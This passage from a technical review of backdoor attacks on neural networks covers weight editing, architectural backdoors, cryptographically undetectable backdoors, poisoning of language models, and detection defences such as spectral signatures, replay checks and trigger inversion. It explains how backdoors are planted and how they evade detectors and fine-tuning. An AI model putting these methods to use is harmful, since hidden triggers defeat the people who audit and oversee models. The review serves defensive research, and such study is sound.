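As a defense, the active party can alter the gradients it sends out. Liu, Zou and colleagues tried adding noise and gradient sparsification, a form of compression that drops 99% or more of the values. Sparsification left attack success high and main-task accuracy low. Noise could stop the backdoor, but only with a large loss of accuracy. In a related CIFAR-10 test, where the aim was to prevent a passive party from working out the labels, main-task accuracy fell from 81.5% to 46.9% with noise and to 18.2% with compression.

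Their own defence, the confusional autoencoder, reduced accuracy much less. The active party trains the network on disguised labels that spread each class over several others, then converts the network's outputs back. Accuracy in the label test stayed above 80%, and in the backdoor tests the method stopped the attack about as well as noise did. It also worked when three of four parties attacked together. The disguised labels have to mix the classes, because the backdoor still worked when they merely swapped one class for another.

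A passive party can also attack after training, because the active party needs its outputs for every prediction. In *Is the Trigger Essential?*, Liu, Lou and colleagues (2026) studied a passive party that follows the rules during training, then replaces its outputs at prediction time with amplified ones typical of the target class. They call this a triggerless backdoor, but it is closer to tampering with inputs than to the other attacks in this section, because the trained model contains no hidden behaviour and nobody has altered a gradient.

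With four passive parties and one known example per class, the attack succeeded 85% to 94% of the time on four image datasets. Three older attacks that do use triggers succeeded at most 12% of the time on those datasets. On Criteo, an advertising dataset, all four attacks succeeded nearly every time. The new attack became weaker with more parties, and its success rate on CINIC-10, a larger dataset related to CIFAR-10, fell to 54% with 32 parties.

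Liu, Lou and colleagues tested nine defences. In two-party training, gradient clipping, compression and a trigger detector had little effect on the triggerless attack, while noise weakened it somewhat. The detector worked well against the older attacks, and strong compression worked against two of those attacks. The table gives the triggerless attack's percentage success rates under the other five defences with four passive parties.

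| Defence | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.97 | 85.08 | 88.54 |
| Marvell, which adds optimised noise to gradients | 80.30 | 77.51 | 80.47 |
| Confusional autoencoder | 86.04 | 84.54 | 88.63 |
| Pruning of suspicious neurons | 89.81 | 84.45 | 90.62 |
| Unlearning of suspicious examples | 91.52 | 84.13 | 88.21 |
| Norm check at prediction time | 0.08 | 36.47 | 62.78 |

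Most of these figures have standard deviations between 4 and 19 points, so the small differences between the training defences mean little. Pruning and unlearning had no planted backdoor to remove, because the attacker had trained honestly. Liu, Lou and colleagues designed the norm check for this attack. During training, the active party records the largest output norm from each passive party. At prediction time, it replaces any output whose norm exceeds that party's maximum. The check worked almost perfectly on handwritten digits. On the more varied photographs of CINIC-10, the norms of honest outputs varied so much that most malicious outputs passed.

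## Experiments that change parameters or architecture outside the training run

An attacker can also plant a backdoor by editing a network's weights after training or by changing its architecture beforehand. In either case, the dataset and the recorded training steps can be free of tampering. Replaying the whole run would still expose edited weights, because the delivered file would not match the last recorded step, but people who download a model rarely have such a record.

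### Editing the weights of a trained network

In *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2021) inserted backdoors directly into trained networks. Their attacker might be a training company, a dishonest employee, or someone who downloads a public model, edits it and uploads it again. The attacker can change every weight but needs only 50 to 250 sample images, not the original training data.

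The method relies on the fact that single neurons can act as logic gates. Take a neuron with the common non-linear function φ(z) = max(0, z), known as a ReLU, and two inputs that are each 0 or 1. If it computes

φ(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

its output is 1 when both inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise, so it works as an "and" gate. In the same way, φ(1 − x) works as "not". With enough of these gates, an attacker could build any rule into an empty network.

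A trained network is harder to edit, because careless changes ruin its accuracy. Hong and colleagues therefore switch off neurons one at a time to find those that accuracy hardly depends on. From these, they pick the ones that already respond a little differently when the trigger is present. They increase the weights leading into these neurons until clean and triggered images produce clearly different activity, then strengthen the neurons' connections to the target class. In some convolutional networks, they also replace a few filters (small grids of weights that slide across an image) with copies of the trigger pattern.

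Hong and colleagues also protect the backdoor from fine-tuning by lowering the biases of the chosen neurons until clean images almost never activate them. Training on clean images then leaves the connections from these neurons almost unchanged, and an inactive ReLU neuron also passes no gradient back to the weights that feed it. This protection lasts only as long as clean images don't activate the neurons.

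The table shows results on four tasks: MNIST, house numbers (SVHN), CIFAR-10, and the faces of public figures (PubFigs). Each range covers results for the different trigger patterns. In a fully connected network, every neuron in one layer connects to every neuron in the next.

| Task and network | Clean accuracy, unedited | Clean accuracy, edited | Attack success, edited | Attack success, poisoned data |
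|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 97% | 94–95% | 100% | 100% |
| SVHN, fully connected | 81% | 80–81% | 96–100% | 93–100% |
| SVHN, convolutional | 89% | 86–88% | 99–100% | 96–98% |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 92% | 91% | 96–100% | 98–100% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 92% | 92% | 100% | 100% |
| PubFigs, Inception-ResNet | 98% | 99% | 99% | 97% |

In the CIFAR-10 and face experiments, the attacker also adjusted the trigger to suit the network. Editing took from a few minutes to an hour.

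### Defence tests on handcrafted backdoors

Hong and colleagues found that poisoning can leave clearer traces in a finished network than editing its parameters directly, which they call handcrafting. Training on poisoned data often creates working triggers that the attacker never intended. In fully connected networks, trigger patterns reconstructed from poisoned models activated the backdoor on 44% to 97% of images, compared with 13% to 19% for those reconstructed from handcrafted models. The difference was smaller in convolutional networks, at 14% to 47% for poisoned models and 15% to 23% for handcrafted ones.

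Other tests were less favourable to handcrafting or gave little evidence about it. Neural Cleanse, the trigger inversion method, flagged handcrafted digit classifiers at most 10% of the time when the trigger was larger than 12 by 12 pixels. But such a trigger covers about a fifth of an MNIST image, and a data poisoner could also choose a large one. Hong and colleagues also pruned filters that clean images rarely activate. On SVHN, handcrafted backdoors then succeeded 89% to 96% of the time, compared with 69% to 80% for poisoned ones. On CIFAR-10 the order was reversed, with 81% to 90% for handcrafted backdoors and 93% to 98% for poisoned ones.

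Adding random noise to the weights left success rates at 98% or higher. The main text also reports at least 98% after clipping large weights, but the detailed results range from 86% to 100%.

### Backdoors in the architecture

Retraining a network from scratch removes a handcrafted backdoor because it discards the attacker's weights. *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) puts the backdoor in the architecture instead, so that it survives retraining. An attacker could publish the code for such a network and wait for others to train it on their own data.

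The backdoor is an extra connection that runs from the input image to a late layer through a trigger detector with no trainable weights. An early version of the detector takes each pixel value v, from −1 for black to 1 for white, and computes

(e^v − 1)¹⁰

This gives about 224 for white, 0 for mid-grey and 0.01 for black. The detector then takes the smallest value in each block of three by three pixels, which is large only if all nine are white. It adds the result to the features entering the last layers. This barely changes the features of most images, but a white block adds values large enough to swamp them. The final version detects a checkerboard by multiplying a measure of the white pixels in a block by a measure of the black ones, so a plain white patch no longer activates it.

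Training cannot change the detector, but the later layers can learn to compensate for it if ordinary images activate it too often. The attacker doesn't know what those layers will learn, so they cannot choose which wrong answer the network will give. One network retrained to recognise faces classified every triggered image as Will Smith, but the attacker could not have chosen him in advance.

Bober-Irizar and colleagues compared three attacks on VGG-11 networks trained on CIFAR-10. They trained 50 models for each attack and, among those with at least 75% clean accuracy, reported the one whose accuracy the trigger reduced by the largest factor. The architectural attack has no target class, so instead of attack success they measured accuracy on triggered images, where guessing would give 10%.

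| Attack | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on triggered images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 77.8% |
| BadNets | 81.2% | 10.1% |
| Handcrafted weights | 77.0% | 19.6% |
| Architectural | 80.2% | 10.0% |

A real attacker could also make many models and release the best, so this selection is reasonable, but the figures do not show how a typical attempt would perform. The handcrafted attack did worse here than in its original paper, where it reduced the CIFAR-10 convolutional network's clean accuracy by only about one percentage point. The network was different and the trigger smaller, and Bober-Irizar and colleagues had less reason to tune the attack than its creators did.

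They then reset the weights of backdoored CIFAR-10 networks and trained them to recognise 12 celebrities, repeating this 50 times per attack. Resetting the weights necessarily removed the BadNets and handcrafted backdoors. The architectural backdoor still reduced accuracy on triggered inputs to chance, with a modest loss of clean accuracy.

This backdoor is easier to find by inspection than altered weights, because it needs a direct path from the input to a late layer. Bober-Irizar and colleagues suggest rejecting any architecture with such a path. Inspection is harder for networks designed by automated search, because their connections are often irregular. Bober-Irizar and colleagues also tried using automated search to find backdoored architectures, but the backdoors it found had little effect and almost all disappeared during fine-tuning.

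### Conflicting results on fine-tuning

Hong and colleagues claim that their backdoors resist fine-tuning. They trained each backdoored network for five more passes on the test images from its original task. Attack success was then 88% to 100% for handcrafted backdoors and 82% to 100% for poisoned ones. By contrast, Bober-Irizar and colleagues found that their handcrafted backdoor disappeared after a single pass, while BadNets faded slowly and the architectural backdoor survived.

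The two tests used different kinds of data. Bober-Irizar and colleagues fine-tuned a German traffic-sign classifier on a smaller set of Belgian signs. The protective biases in a handcrafted network keep certain neurons inactive on images like those the attacker used to set the biases. If Belgian photographs activate these neurons, training can change their connections again. This would explain the sudden loss, but neither paper tested it.

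The backdoors may also have differed in strength at the start. Hong and colleagues' networks began with success rates of at least 96%, while a network qualified for the traffic-sign test if the trigger cut its accuracy in half and its clean accuracy was at least 75%. The main chart shows only one network per attack, but a second chart covers more networks and shows both weight-based backdoors weakening.

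Hong and colleagues' results are therefore evidence that the backdoor persists through brief fine-tuning on the same task. They are only weak evidence about whether it persists when a user adapts a downloaded model to a new task, which is a common reason for downloading one. Hong and colleagues accept that enough fine-tuning will always remove the backdoor.

### What "undetectable" means

A backdoor that survives every existing defence might still fail against a future one. Hong and colleagues believe that no defence can stop all backdoors, but that some defence exists for any particular backdoored network. They base this on an analogy with malicious code in compiled software, not on a proof.

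Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, instead define undetectability against every efficient observer. The observer receives either a clean or a backdoored network and has to decide which it is. Its advantage is

|P(answers "backdoored" when it is) − P(answers "backdoored" when it is not)|

A perfect detector has an advantage of 1, and guessing has an advantage of 0. A backdoor is undetectable if this advantage is negligible for every algorithm whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the network's size. "Black-box" and "white-box" describe the observer's access here, not the attacker's. A black-box observer can only submit inputs and see the outputs, while a white-box observer can read every weight.

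Their first construction works on any classifier and uses digital signatures. The owner of a secret key can sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. The attacker adds a signature checker to the network that treats part of each input as a message and another part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the checker overrides the network's output. If one-way functions (easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist, nobody without the secret key can efficiently find an input on which the original and backdoored networks differ. A white-box observer might still see the checker, so the guarantee holds only for black-box access.

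Goldwasser and colleagues also proved that this kind of backdoor can survive any amount of fine-tuning. They showed how to rewrite any network, with one additional layer, so that its gradient is zero for every loss and gradient descent changes nothing. But a user would probably notice that training had no effect.

Their white-box construction applies to random Fourier features, a method that uses one hidden layer of cosine neurons:

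h(x) = sign( Σ w_i cos(2π(g_i·x + b_i)) )

The training program chooses g_i and b_i at random and learns only the output weights w_i. The attacker replaces the random numbers with ones that contain a hidden pattern. Adding a secret vector to the input then shifts every g_i·x by about a whole number plus one half. This reverses the sign of each cosine term, so the classifier's answer flips. If certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard, no efficient algorithm can distinguish the attacker's numbers from random ones, even with access to the weights and training data.

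The trainer does all the other calculations honestly. A check that replayed training with the recorded random numbers, without verifying their source, would pass this network, just as it would pass Shumailov and colleagues' malicious batches. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that, to guard against this, a customer would have to supply the random numbers or make the trainer prove where they came from.

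Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction for networks with one hidden layer of random ReLU neurons. Most networks in use also train their hidden layers, and they leave open whether the white-box backdoors could survive that training.

### Hiding a backdoor in a pre-trained classifier

*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* extends white-box proofs to pre-trained image classifiers, including convolutional networks and vision transformers. The attack edits only the fully connected layers at the end. If w_j is the list of weights leading into neuron j, the attacker replaces it, for selected neurons, with

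w_j + η_j + ξ_j s

Here η_j is random noise with variance τ² in every coordinate, s is a secret direction with only a few non-zero coordinates, and ξ_j is a random number with variance σ². The attacker designs a trigger that shifts the network's internal features along s, and the edited weights turn this shift into a higher score for the target class. Clean images have little component along s.

The proof compares this network with a clean copy that has the noise η_j but not the term ξ_j s. To distinguish them, an observer must determine whether the weights vary slightly more along some unknown sparse direction, which is the detection version of sparse principal component analysis (sparse PCA). If a layer has 512 inputs and s has 22 non-zero coordinates, there are about 2 × 10³⁸ possible sets of coordinates, too many to check one by one. The proof assumes that no efficient algorithm can detect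 such a direction when σ² is small enough relative to τ².

The four constructions offer different guarantees:

| Construction | What the observer sees | Hardness assumption | Networks covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature checker | Answers to chosen inputs | One-way functions exist | Any classifier |
| Random Fourier features | All weights and the training data | Lattice problems are hard | One hidden layer of random cosine neurons |
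| Random ReLU features | All weights and the training data | Sparse PCA is hard | One hidden layer of random ReLU neurons |
| Sparse direction in trained weights | All weights | Sparse PCA is hard | Pre-trained image classifiers with fully connected final layers |

The last construction compares the backdoored model with a noisy copy of the original, not with the original file. The noisy copies gave the same answers as the originals on 97.2% to 99.97% of test images, so they can fairly be called clean. But a repository that held the original could still detect that the weights had been changed and reject the file without knowing whether it contained a backdoor.

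The guarantee is also asymptotic, because the observer's advantage approaches zero as the layers get wider, but the proof doesn't bound it for a network of a particular size. In the experiments, the noisy copies of ResNet-18 averaged 86.8% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and the backdoored versions 78.3%. On SVHN, the averages were 94.3% and 85.2%. An observer who knew what accuracy to expect could often tell the two apart by testing them on clean images. The vision transformers lost at most 1.4 points on average, so this test would work much less well on them.

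Three existing detectors had an average advantage of 0.12 across nine combinations of network and dataset, although one detector reached 0.50 on two of the combinations. Each figure comes from only ten pairs of models. Average attack success ranged from 60.8% to 99.6%.

The backdoor was hard to detect, but fine-tuning on a small clean dataset sometimes largely removed it. After 20 passes over that dataset, attack success fell from 80.4% to 3.1% for ResNet-18 on SVHN but stayed above 99% for two of the three CIFAR-10 networks.

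### Whether poisoning can hide a backdoor this well

Goldwasser and colleagues doubt that data poisoning could produce a white-box undetectable backdoor, because existing defences can find statistical traces of poisoned data. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves a related but different limit concerning the rule that decides whether an input counts as a trigger.

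If this rule affects training only through the labels of the poisoned examples, then a successful attack means the training program has learned the rule from those examples. A defender with equally many labelled examples of the same kind can run the same program and learn the rule too. An attacker therefore cannot use this kind of poisoning to plant a rule that is too hard to learn.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with seven to nine billion parameters, using sequences of 16 numbers as inputs. One secret rule depended on the number in a single position. With 10,000 triggered examples, the attacker's models recognised triggers with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models reconstructed the rule with 85% to 93% accuracy. For another rule, which depended on a weighted sum of all 16 numbers with secret weights, both the attacker's and the defender's models stayed at about 50%,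 no better than chance, although the attacker's models had memorised most of their training examples.

The theorem does not show that a defender can tell whether a model has a backdoor. It assumes that the defender already has labelled examples of triggered inputs, which may be very hard to get. It also excludes poisoned inputs designed with knowledge of the secret rule, so it does not cover gradient matching.

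Kaneko allows the attacker to run the training, as long as the rule enters only through labels. The argument therefore seems to apply to the basic blind attack too, because that attack's loss code trains the network on triggered copies with the attacker's labels. If so, changing the loss this way would not give an attacker the cryptographic protection that is possible with control of the weights or the random numbers.

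## Tests of detection: the data, the training run and the finished model

In their survey, Belgoumri and colleagues call data poisoning attacks "easier to mount, and harder to detect" than attacks that send false updates, even when a single organisation does all the training. They offer this as an observation and cite no test of it. *The Eminence in Shadow* and the work of Farhadkhani and colleagues contain milder versions of this claim.

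Other researchers argue that attacks on the training process can be harder to detect than poisoned data. Shumailov and colleagues argue that altered data exposes an attack, and they consider it an advantage that their malicious sampler leaves every training example unchanged. Goldwasser and colleagues expect poisoned data to leave statistical traces that someone with control over training could avoid. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov claim that their compromised loss code can evade any defence known at the time.

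Whether gradient manipulation is easier to detect than trigger-only poisoning depends on what the defender can examine: the stored data, the training run or the finished model. The two camps disagree less than it seems, because they assume different defenders. The operator of a federated server receives updates but no data, and so is more likely to notice a strange update than a strange example. A person who checks a dataset can only find attacks that change it.

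### The stored data

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, look for poisoned images in the representations that a network learns from them. The user first trains a network on the suspect dataset. For each image x_i, R(x_i) is the list of activities in one of the network's later layers, and R̄ is the average of these lists over all images with the same label. The user then finds v, the direction along which the images of that class vary most, and gives each image the score

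τ_i = ((R(x_i) − R̄)·v)²

Suppose a class contains 95 clean images at position 0 along v and 5 triggered images at position 10. The average position is 0.5, so each clean image scores 0.25 and each triggered image scores 90.25. The user removes the images with the highest scores and trains a new network on the rest.

This works if the two groups are far enough apart. Tran and colleagues proved that a sufficient condition is

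‖μ_clean − μ_poison‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε

where the two μs are the groups' average representations, σ² is an upper limit on the variance of either group in any direction, and ε is the poisoned share of the class. At a share of 10%, the averages have to be about 7.7σ apart, and at 5% about 11σ. The method did not work on raw pixels, where images of the same class vary too much. Training helps to separate the groups because the trigger alone is enough to predict the label, so the network learns to amplify it.

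In their main tests on CIFAR-10, Tran and colleagues planted eight backdoors, using poisoned images equal to 5% or 10% of the 5,000 images in the target class. One round of removal left no poisoned images in nine of the 16 runs, and 57 out of 250 in the worst run. After retraining, the attack success rate was always within one percentage point of the rate for a network trained on clean data. The most poisoned images remained in the runs where the network had learned the backdoor least well. In the worst run, before removal, the attack succeeded only 74% of the time.

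The method cleans a dataset without determining whether anyone has poisoned it. The user must supply an upper limit on the number of poisoned images, and the method removes 1.5 times that number from every class. With a limit of 500, it discards 750 of the 5,000 images in each class, including classes that contain no poison.

*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* describes a method meant to identify which classes contain poison. The user trains a network on the suspect data, records the activations in its last hidden layer for each example, and separates them by label. A standard statistical method reduces each example's activations to ten numbers, and a clustering algorithm then divides each class into two groups. The algorithm always produces two groups, so the user still has to work out whether one of them is poison.

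The most reliable method was to train another network without one of the groups, then use it to classify the images left out. It should mostly agree with their labels if they are genuine, but if they are triggered sevens labelled as fives, it should mostly classify them as sevens. The user divides the number of images classified as their own label by the number classified as the most common other class, and treats a ratio below 1 as a sign of poison. In the published comparison, this ratio was at most 0.13 for poisoned groups and at least 3.5 for clean ones.

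With 10% of the MNIST data poisoned, clustering separated poisoned from clean images with 99.97% accuracy, compared with 58.6% on raw pixels. It made no errors on traffic signs or film reviews. It also worked when a class contained several natural groups, such as sevens, eights and nines under one label. However, the triggers were conspicuous: a fixed pattern of pixels, a simulated Post-it note and an unusual signature at the end of a review. The attackers in these experiments also could not influence training. When Tan and Shokri changed the loss to make clean and triggered images produce similar hidden activity, a related defence failed.

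Activation-gradient detection uses the gradient of the loss with respect to a layer's activities. For the last hidden layer, with the logarithmic loss, this is

∂L/∂a = Σ_k (p_k − y_k) w_k

where w_k is the list of weights leading to class k. Its direction depends on which wrong classes still receive some probability. For a genuine 5, these will usually be digits that look like a 5. For a triggered 7 labelled as 5, class 7 may still receive a good deal. The method's designers found that these directions were much more spread out in the attacker's target class than in a clean class. They use this spread to identify the target class, then remove the images whose gradients differ most from those of a few trusted examples. Despite its name, the method looks for poisoned data. The gradients it examines are correct ones, and it does not check whether anyone tampered with an update.

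Filters like these become less reliable as conditions change. Wu and colleagues tested several attacks on CIFAR-10, poisoning from 0.1% to 10% of the dataset. After they applied activation clustering or spectral signatures, attacks generally succeeded more often as the share of poison rose. Tran and colleagues had found that more poison was easier to remove, but their 10% was a share of one class, or about 1% of the whole dataset. Ten percent of the whole dataset is 5,000 images, as many as the target class originally contained. If the attacker relabels all of them as that class, poison makes up about half of it, and both methods rely on poison being a minority. This probably explains at least part of the difference.

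None of these methods can find an attack that leaves the stored data clean, such as one that uses compromised loss code, a malicious sampler or an edit to finished weights. Some defences train a reference network on trusted data for comparison, but Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov point out that compromised code would plant the backdoor in that network too. They also note that people who trust their training data have little reason to run a poison detector.

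### Signs during the training run

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's attack changes the training code, and they acknowledge that code inspection can find it. They regarded manual review as the only existing protection against malicious code in open-source training software. Automated tests would not have helped much, because those in the three popular code collections they examined checked that the loss had the right dimensions but did not check its value. Values are harder to test because results on graphics processors vary slightly from run to run. Code review cannot reveal trigger-only poisoning, because it leaves the code unchanged.

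Extra computing time and memory are weaker evidence, because changing the batch size can greatly affect both. A user would have to know how much time and memory honest training normally takes, and Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov say that many popular frameworks have no such baselines.

A defender can also examine the gradients. *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* compared the average gradients of clean and poisoned examples on Fashion-MNIST by the ratio of their lengths and the cosine of the angle between them. For poison meant to reduce accuracy, the experimenters laid pictures of coats over pictures of dresses and labelled the results as dresses. The poisoned gradients were longer than the clean ones and pointed against them, more so when the coat was more visible.

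In a backdoor experiment, researchers put a white square in the corner of 1% of the images, labelled these as coats, and retrained an already trained network for 20 passes. The poisoned gradients were much longer than the clean ones at first, but the difference faded, and both the length ratio and the cosine approached zero by the end. The gradient formula for the last layer, (p_k − y_k)a_j, suggests why. When the network first receives a triggered shirt labelled as a coat, it gives "coat" a low probability, so the error p_k − y_k is large. After it has learned the trigger, that probability is close to 1 and the example adds almost nothing to the gradient. A defender who checks gradients only near the end of training could therefore miss the backdoor.

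Wu and colleagues found a similar pattern on CIFAR-10 with Blended, an attack that lays a faint trigger over the whole image. Poisoned examples had much larger gradients than clean ones, especially early in training, at every poisoning rate and trigger strength tested. The poisoned examples' gradients were also more alike than the clean ones', presumably because they all pushed the network towards the same class. But with only 0.1% of the data poisoned, these gradients had little effect on the overall update, so a defender who records only the average for each batch might not notice them.

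Both sets of experiments measured correctly computed gradients on poisoned data. They show that data poisoning leaves traces in the gradients, which weakens the argument that only gradient manipulation makes gradients look abnormal. The experimenters knew which examples were poisoned, whereas a defender has to find them. Abnormal gradients may be even less useful against compromised loss code, because the basic blind attack affects every batch, leaving no clean batches for comparison.

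The loss on individual examples has similar limits. ABL, a defence in Wu and colleagues' benchmark, uses differences in loss early in training to isolate suspicious examples. When one clean-label attack poisoned 5% of CIFAR-10, all 500 examples that ABL isolated were clean. When the attack poisoned 10%, all 500 were poisoned. Wu and colleagues confirmed that networks usually learn triggered examples faster than clean ones, but BadNets was an exception. They suggest that random changes to the images during training made its small trigger harder to learn. Research from 2026 finds that logged loss values are not enough to show that training was honest.

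Some defences limit unusual gradients instead of detecting them. DP-SGD, for example, clips each example's gradient and adds random noise. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov tried it while fine-tuning an ImageNet network, with settings strong enough to stop trigger-only poisoning of 1% of the data. The blind attack still succeeded 99% of the time, and clean accuracy was about 66%, the same as without the attack. DP-SGD relies on poisoned examples being rare, so the blind attack did better partly because it uses much more triggered data.

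### Comparing the calculation with a trusted graph

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov propose checking the calculation that produces the loss. Training software records the operations that lead from the input to the loss in a computational graph, which it uses for backpropagation. The blind attack has to send triggered copies through the network, so it adds operations to this graph. An expert could inspect and sign the graph of a training step without the attack once, and the training program would then compare the graph from each new step with the signed one.

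The program has to do this at every step, because an attack that affects only some batches can still plant a strong backdoor. Counting calls to the loss function is not enough, because malicious code can compute a loss without calling it. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov built a prototype that displayed the differences between an honest ResNet-18 graph and one from their single-pixel ImageNet attack. They did not measure how often the check would raise false alarms in ordinary projects, where programmers change loss functions for legitimate reasons.

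The check assumes that the attacker can change only the loss code and cannot replace the signed graph. It might miss an attacker who changes the gradient after backpropagation. Poisoned examples would always pass, because the program runs the same operations on a triggered image as on any other.

### Replaying recorded steps

A replay check can expose tampering with either the loss or the gradient. For each step, the training program records the parameters θ_t, the batch B_t, any random choices, and the parameters θ_{t+1} after the update. The checker then recomputes the step with independent code and measures the distance

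d = ‖θ_{t+1} − (θ_t − η∇L(θ_t, B_t))‖

where L is the agreed loss. If someone added a vector e to the gradient, the recorded update was −η(∇L + e), so d = η‖e‖.

In the earlier two-parameter example of the blind attack, the main task's gradient was (1, 0) and the compromised loss produced the gradient (4/13, 6/13). With a learning rate of 0.1, a step using the main task's gradient would change the parameters by (−0.1, 0), but the recorded step changed them by about (−0.031, −0.046). The two results are about 0.083 apart, far more than rounding could explain.

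Now suppose the triggered images are in B_t because someone put them in the dataset. The original program and the checker both include their gradients, so d is zero apart from rounding. An attacker who uses hidden loss code and one who poisons the data can cause exactly the same update, but a replay check will expose only the first. This is the best argument that gradient manipulation is easier to detect. If the first attacker also falsified the record to include the triggered copies, the replay would pass, but a data detector could then find the copies in the record.

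The checker needs independent code, because running the same compromised loss function with the same batch and random numbers would produce the same malicious update and a perfect match. Rewriting only the loss function may not be enough. Li, Zhou and colleagues hid their attack in the code that defines the model, so a checker who imported that code would import the attack too. Ideally, the checker would use separate implementations of the model, loss, data preparation and optimiser. Shared libraries and compilers would remain a possible weakness.

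Even two training programs that nobody has tampered with rarely produce identical numbers. Computers round the result of each calculation, so the order of additions can affect the total. With three significant digits, for example, adding 0.004 to 1.00 gives 1.00 after rounding, and adding another 0.004 gives 1.00 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.008, and the total then rounds to 1.01. Real training programs keep more digits, but they add millions of numbers, and graphics processors may add them in a different order each time.

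The checker therefore has to allow some tolerance. A sensible way to choose it is to repeat honest steps on several machines and measure how much the results differ. If the tolerance is too small, honest training fails the check, and if it is too large, small changes to the gradient pass. Replaying many steps in a row requires a larger tolerance than replaying one, because an early rounding difference changes the parameters used to compute every later gradient. Saving checkpoints often keeps the replays short but takes up storage. One copy of a three-billion-parameter model takes 6 GB at two bytes per parameter, and the checker also needs the values that an optimiser such as Adam stores.

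The checker may save work by replaying only a random sample of steps. If a share f of the steps involved tampering, the probability that n randomly chosen steps include at least one of them is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

One version of the blind attack changed 10% of the batches, so 29 checks would have a 95% chance of finding a changed step. If the attacker changed one step in a thousand, the same chance would require 2,995 checks. The attacker must also be unable to predict which steps the checker will choose.

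Proof-of-learning is a formal version of replay. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues proposed it in 2021 so that developers could prove they had trained a model themselves. The developer keeps a record of checkpoints, batches and settings, and a verifier recomputes selected steps, concentrating on the largest updates. They intended faking a record to require at least as much computation as training the model. In 2022, Zhang, Liu and colleagues used less computation than real training requires to construct false records that passed verification.

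Their result shows the risk of allowing a loose tolerance and of trusting records that an untrusted party can write afterwards. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* gives more support to strict checks. It found that existing methods for substituting false batches did not reproduce the original gradients closely enough to escape detection by a verifier. A tolerance close to the numerical noise is therefore much more useful than a generous one. Proof-of-learning also has a different purpose from backdoor detection, and a developer who trained honestly on poisoned data would have a genuine proof of learning for a backdoored model.

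Replay is therefore a strong test of whether an update follows from a batch, but it requires records that many defenders will not have.

### Searching the finished model

Trigger inversion needs only the model and a small set of clean inputs. Neural Cleanse represents a possible trigger by a pattern Δ and a mask M, whose values between 0 and 1 determine how much of each pixel the pattern replaces:

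A(x) = (1 − M)x + MΔ

For each class t, the defender keeps the network fixed and uses gradients to find the mask and pattern that minimise

Σ L(F_θ(A(x)), t) + λ‖M‖₁

The first term is small when the network assigns all the altered images to class t. The second term penalises large masks, and λ sets the balance between the two. Any network will assign an image to the wrong class if the defender replaces enough of it, so the sign of a backdoor is a class for which an unusually small mask is enough.

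Trigger inversion suits triggers that an attacker can paste onto any image. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov note that it cannot, by construction, find triggers that are natural features of the input or physical objects in a scene. Zhu, Tang and colleagues report in *Gradient Shaping* that trigger inversion won nine of the eleven rounds of TrojAI, a competition for detecting backdoored models, and that methods that analyse the weights won the other two.

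To find out why inversion works so well, Zhu and colleagues measured each backdoor's trigger effective radius. This is the smallest change within the trigger area that makes the network stop giving the attacker's answer, averaged over many triggered images. A large radius means many imperfect versions of the trigger also work, so a search can succeed without finding the exact pattern. If the radius is small, the network's output changes sharply around the trigger. The search can then step over the right pattern or settle on another one, because most of the surrounding area gives it no useful slope to follow.

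One study tested how well Neural Cleanse separated backdoored models from clean ones across ten attacks on CIFAR-10, with ten clean and ten backdoored models for each attack. The attacks included BadNets, which needs only poisoned data, and LIRA and WaNet, which need control over training. Attacks with a larger radius were generally easier to detect, and the radius accounted for about 60% of the variation (r² = 0.60). The evidence is moderate because only ten attacks were compared.

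Zhu and colleagues conclude that existing loss-manipulation and data-poisoning methods both tend to produce backdoors that are easy to invert. Networks often tolerated more noise on the trigger than on the features they used for their ordinary task, but a backdoor can work without such a large tolerance, or radius. Their own technique, GRASP, produces backdoors with a smaller radius through data poisoning alone, without knowledge of the model's parameters or the rest of the training data. They report that it defeated Neural Cleanse and three other inversion methods. An attacker can therefore make a backdoor hard to invert without manipulating the loss or the gradients, and a detector that finds ordinary poisoned models may fail on a more carefully poisoned one.

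### Tests on blind backdoors

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov tested Neural Cleanse on three ResNet-18 ImageNet networks: a clean one, one with an ordinary blind backdoor, and one whose compromised loss included an additional objective meant to defeat the detector. The trigger was the nine-pixel pattern from their earlier experiments. Neural Cleanse clearly identified this small trigger in the ordinary backdoored network. For the network with the additional objective, it found only a large mask, larger than the one for the clean network.

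They repeated the comparison using SentiNet, which finds the parts of an image that most influence the network's answer and checks whether pasting them onto other images produces the same answer. SentiNet's map of these parts revealed the trigger in the ordinary backdoored network but not in the version designed to evade detection. The table shows the results for these versions and for the attack under DP-SGD.

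| Defence that the attack had to pass | Clean accuracy | Change in clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 68.20% | −0.9 points | 99.94% |
| SentiNet | 68.76% | −0.3 points | 99.97% |
| DP-SGD | 66.01% | 0.0 points | 99.15% |

In the ordinary blind backdoor attack, the attacker manipulated the loss at every affected step, yet an existing detector could still find the trigger in the finished network. Loss manipulation did not hide the backdoor by itself, but it let the attacker add an objective aimed at a particular defence, which slightly reduced accuracy. Someone who only poisons data has fewer ways to do this, though GRASP shows that they still have some.

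Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov conclude that their attack can evade any known defence, but their experiments do not establish this. They chose one representative from each of several groups of defences and argued that similar methods would fail in the same way. The detection results also compare individual networks, so they do not show how often the detectors would succeed across many models. A defender could respond with a method that the attacker had not planned for, and a blind attacker would be unable to adapt.

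### Poisoning and training control in BackdoorBench

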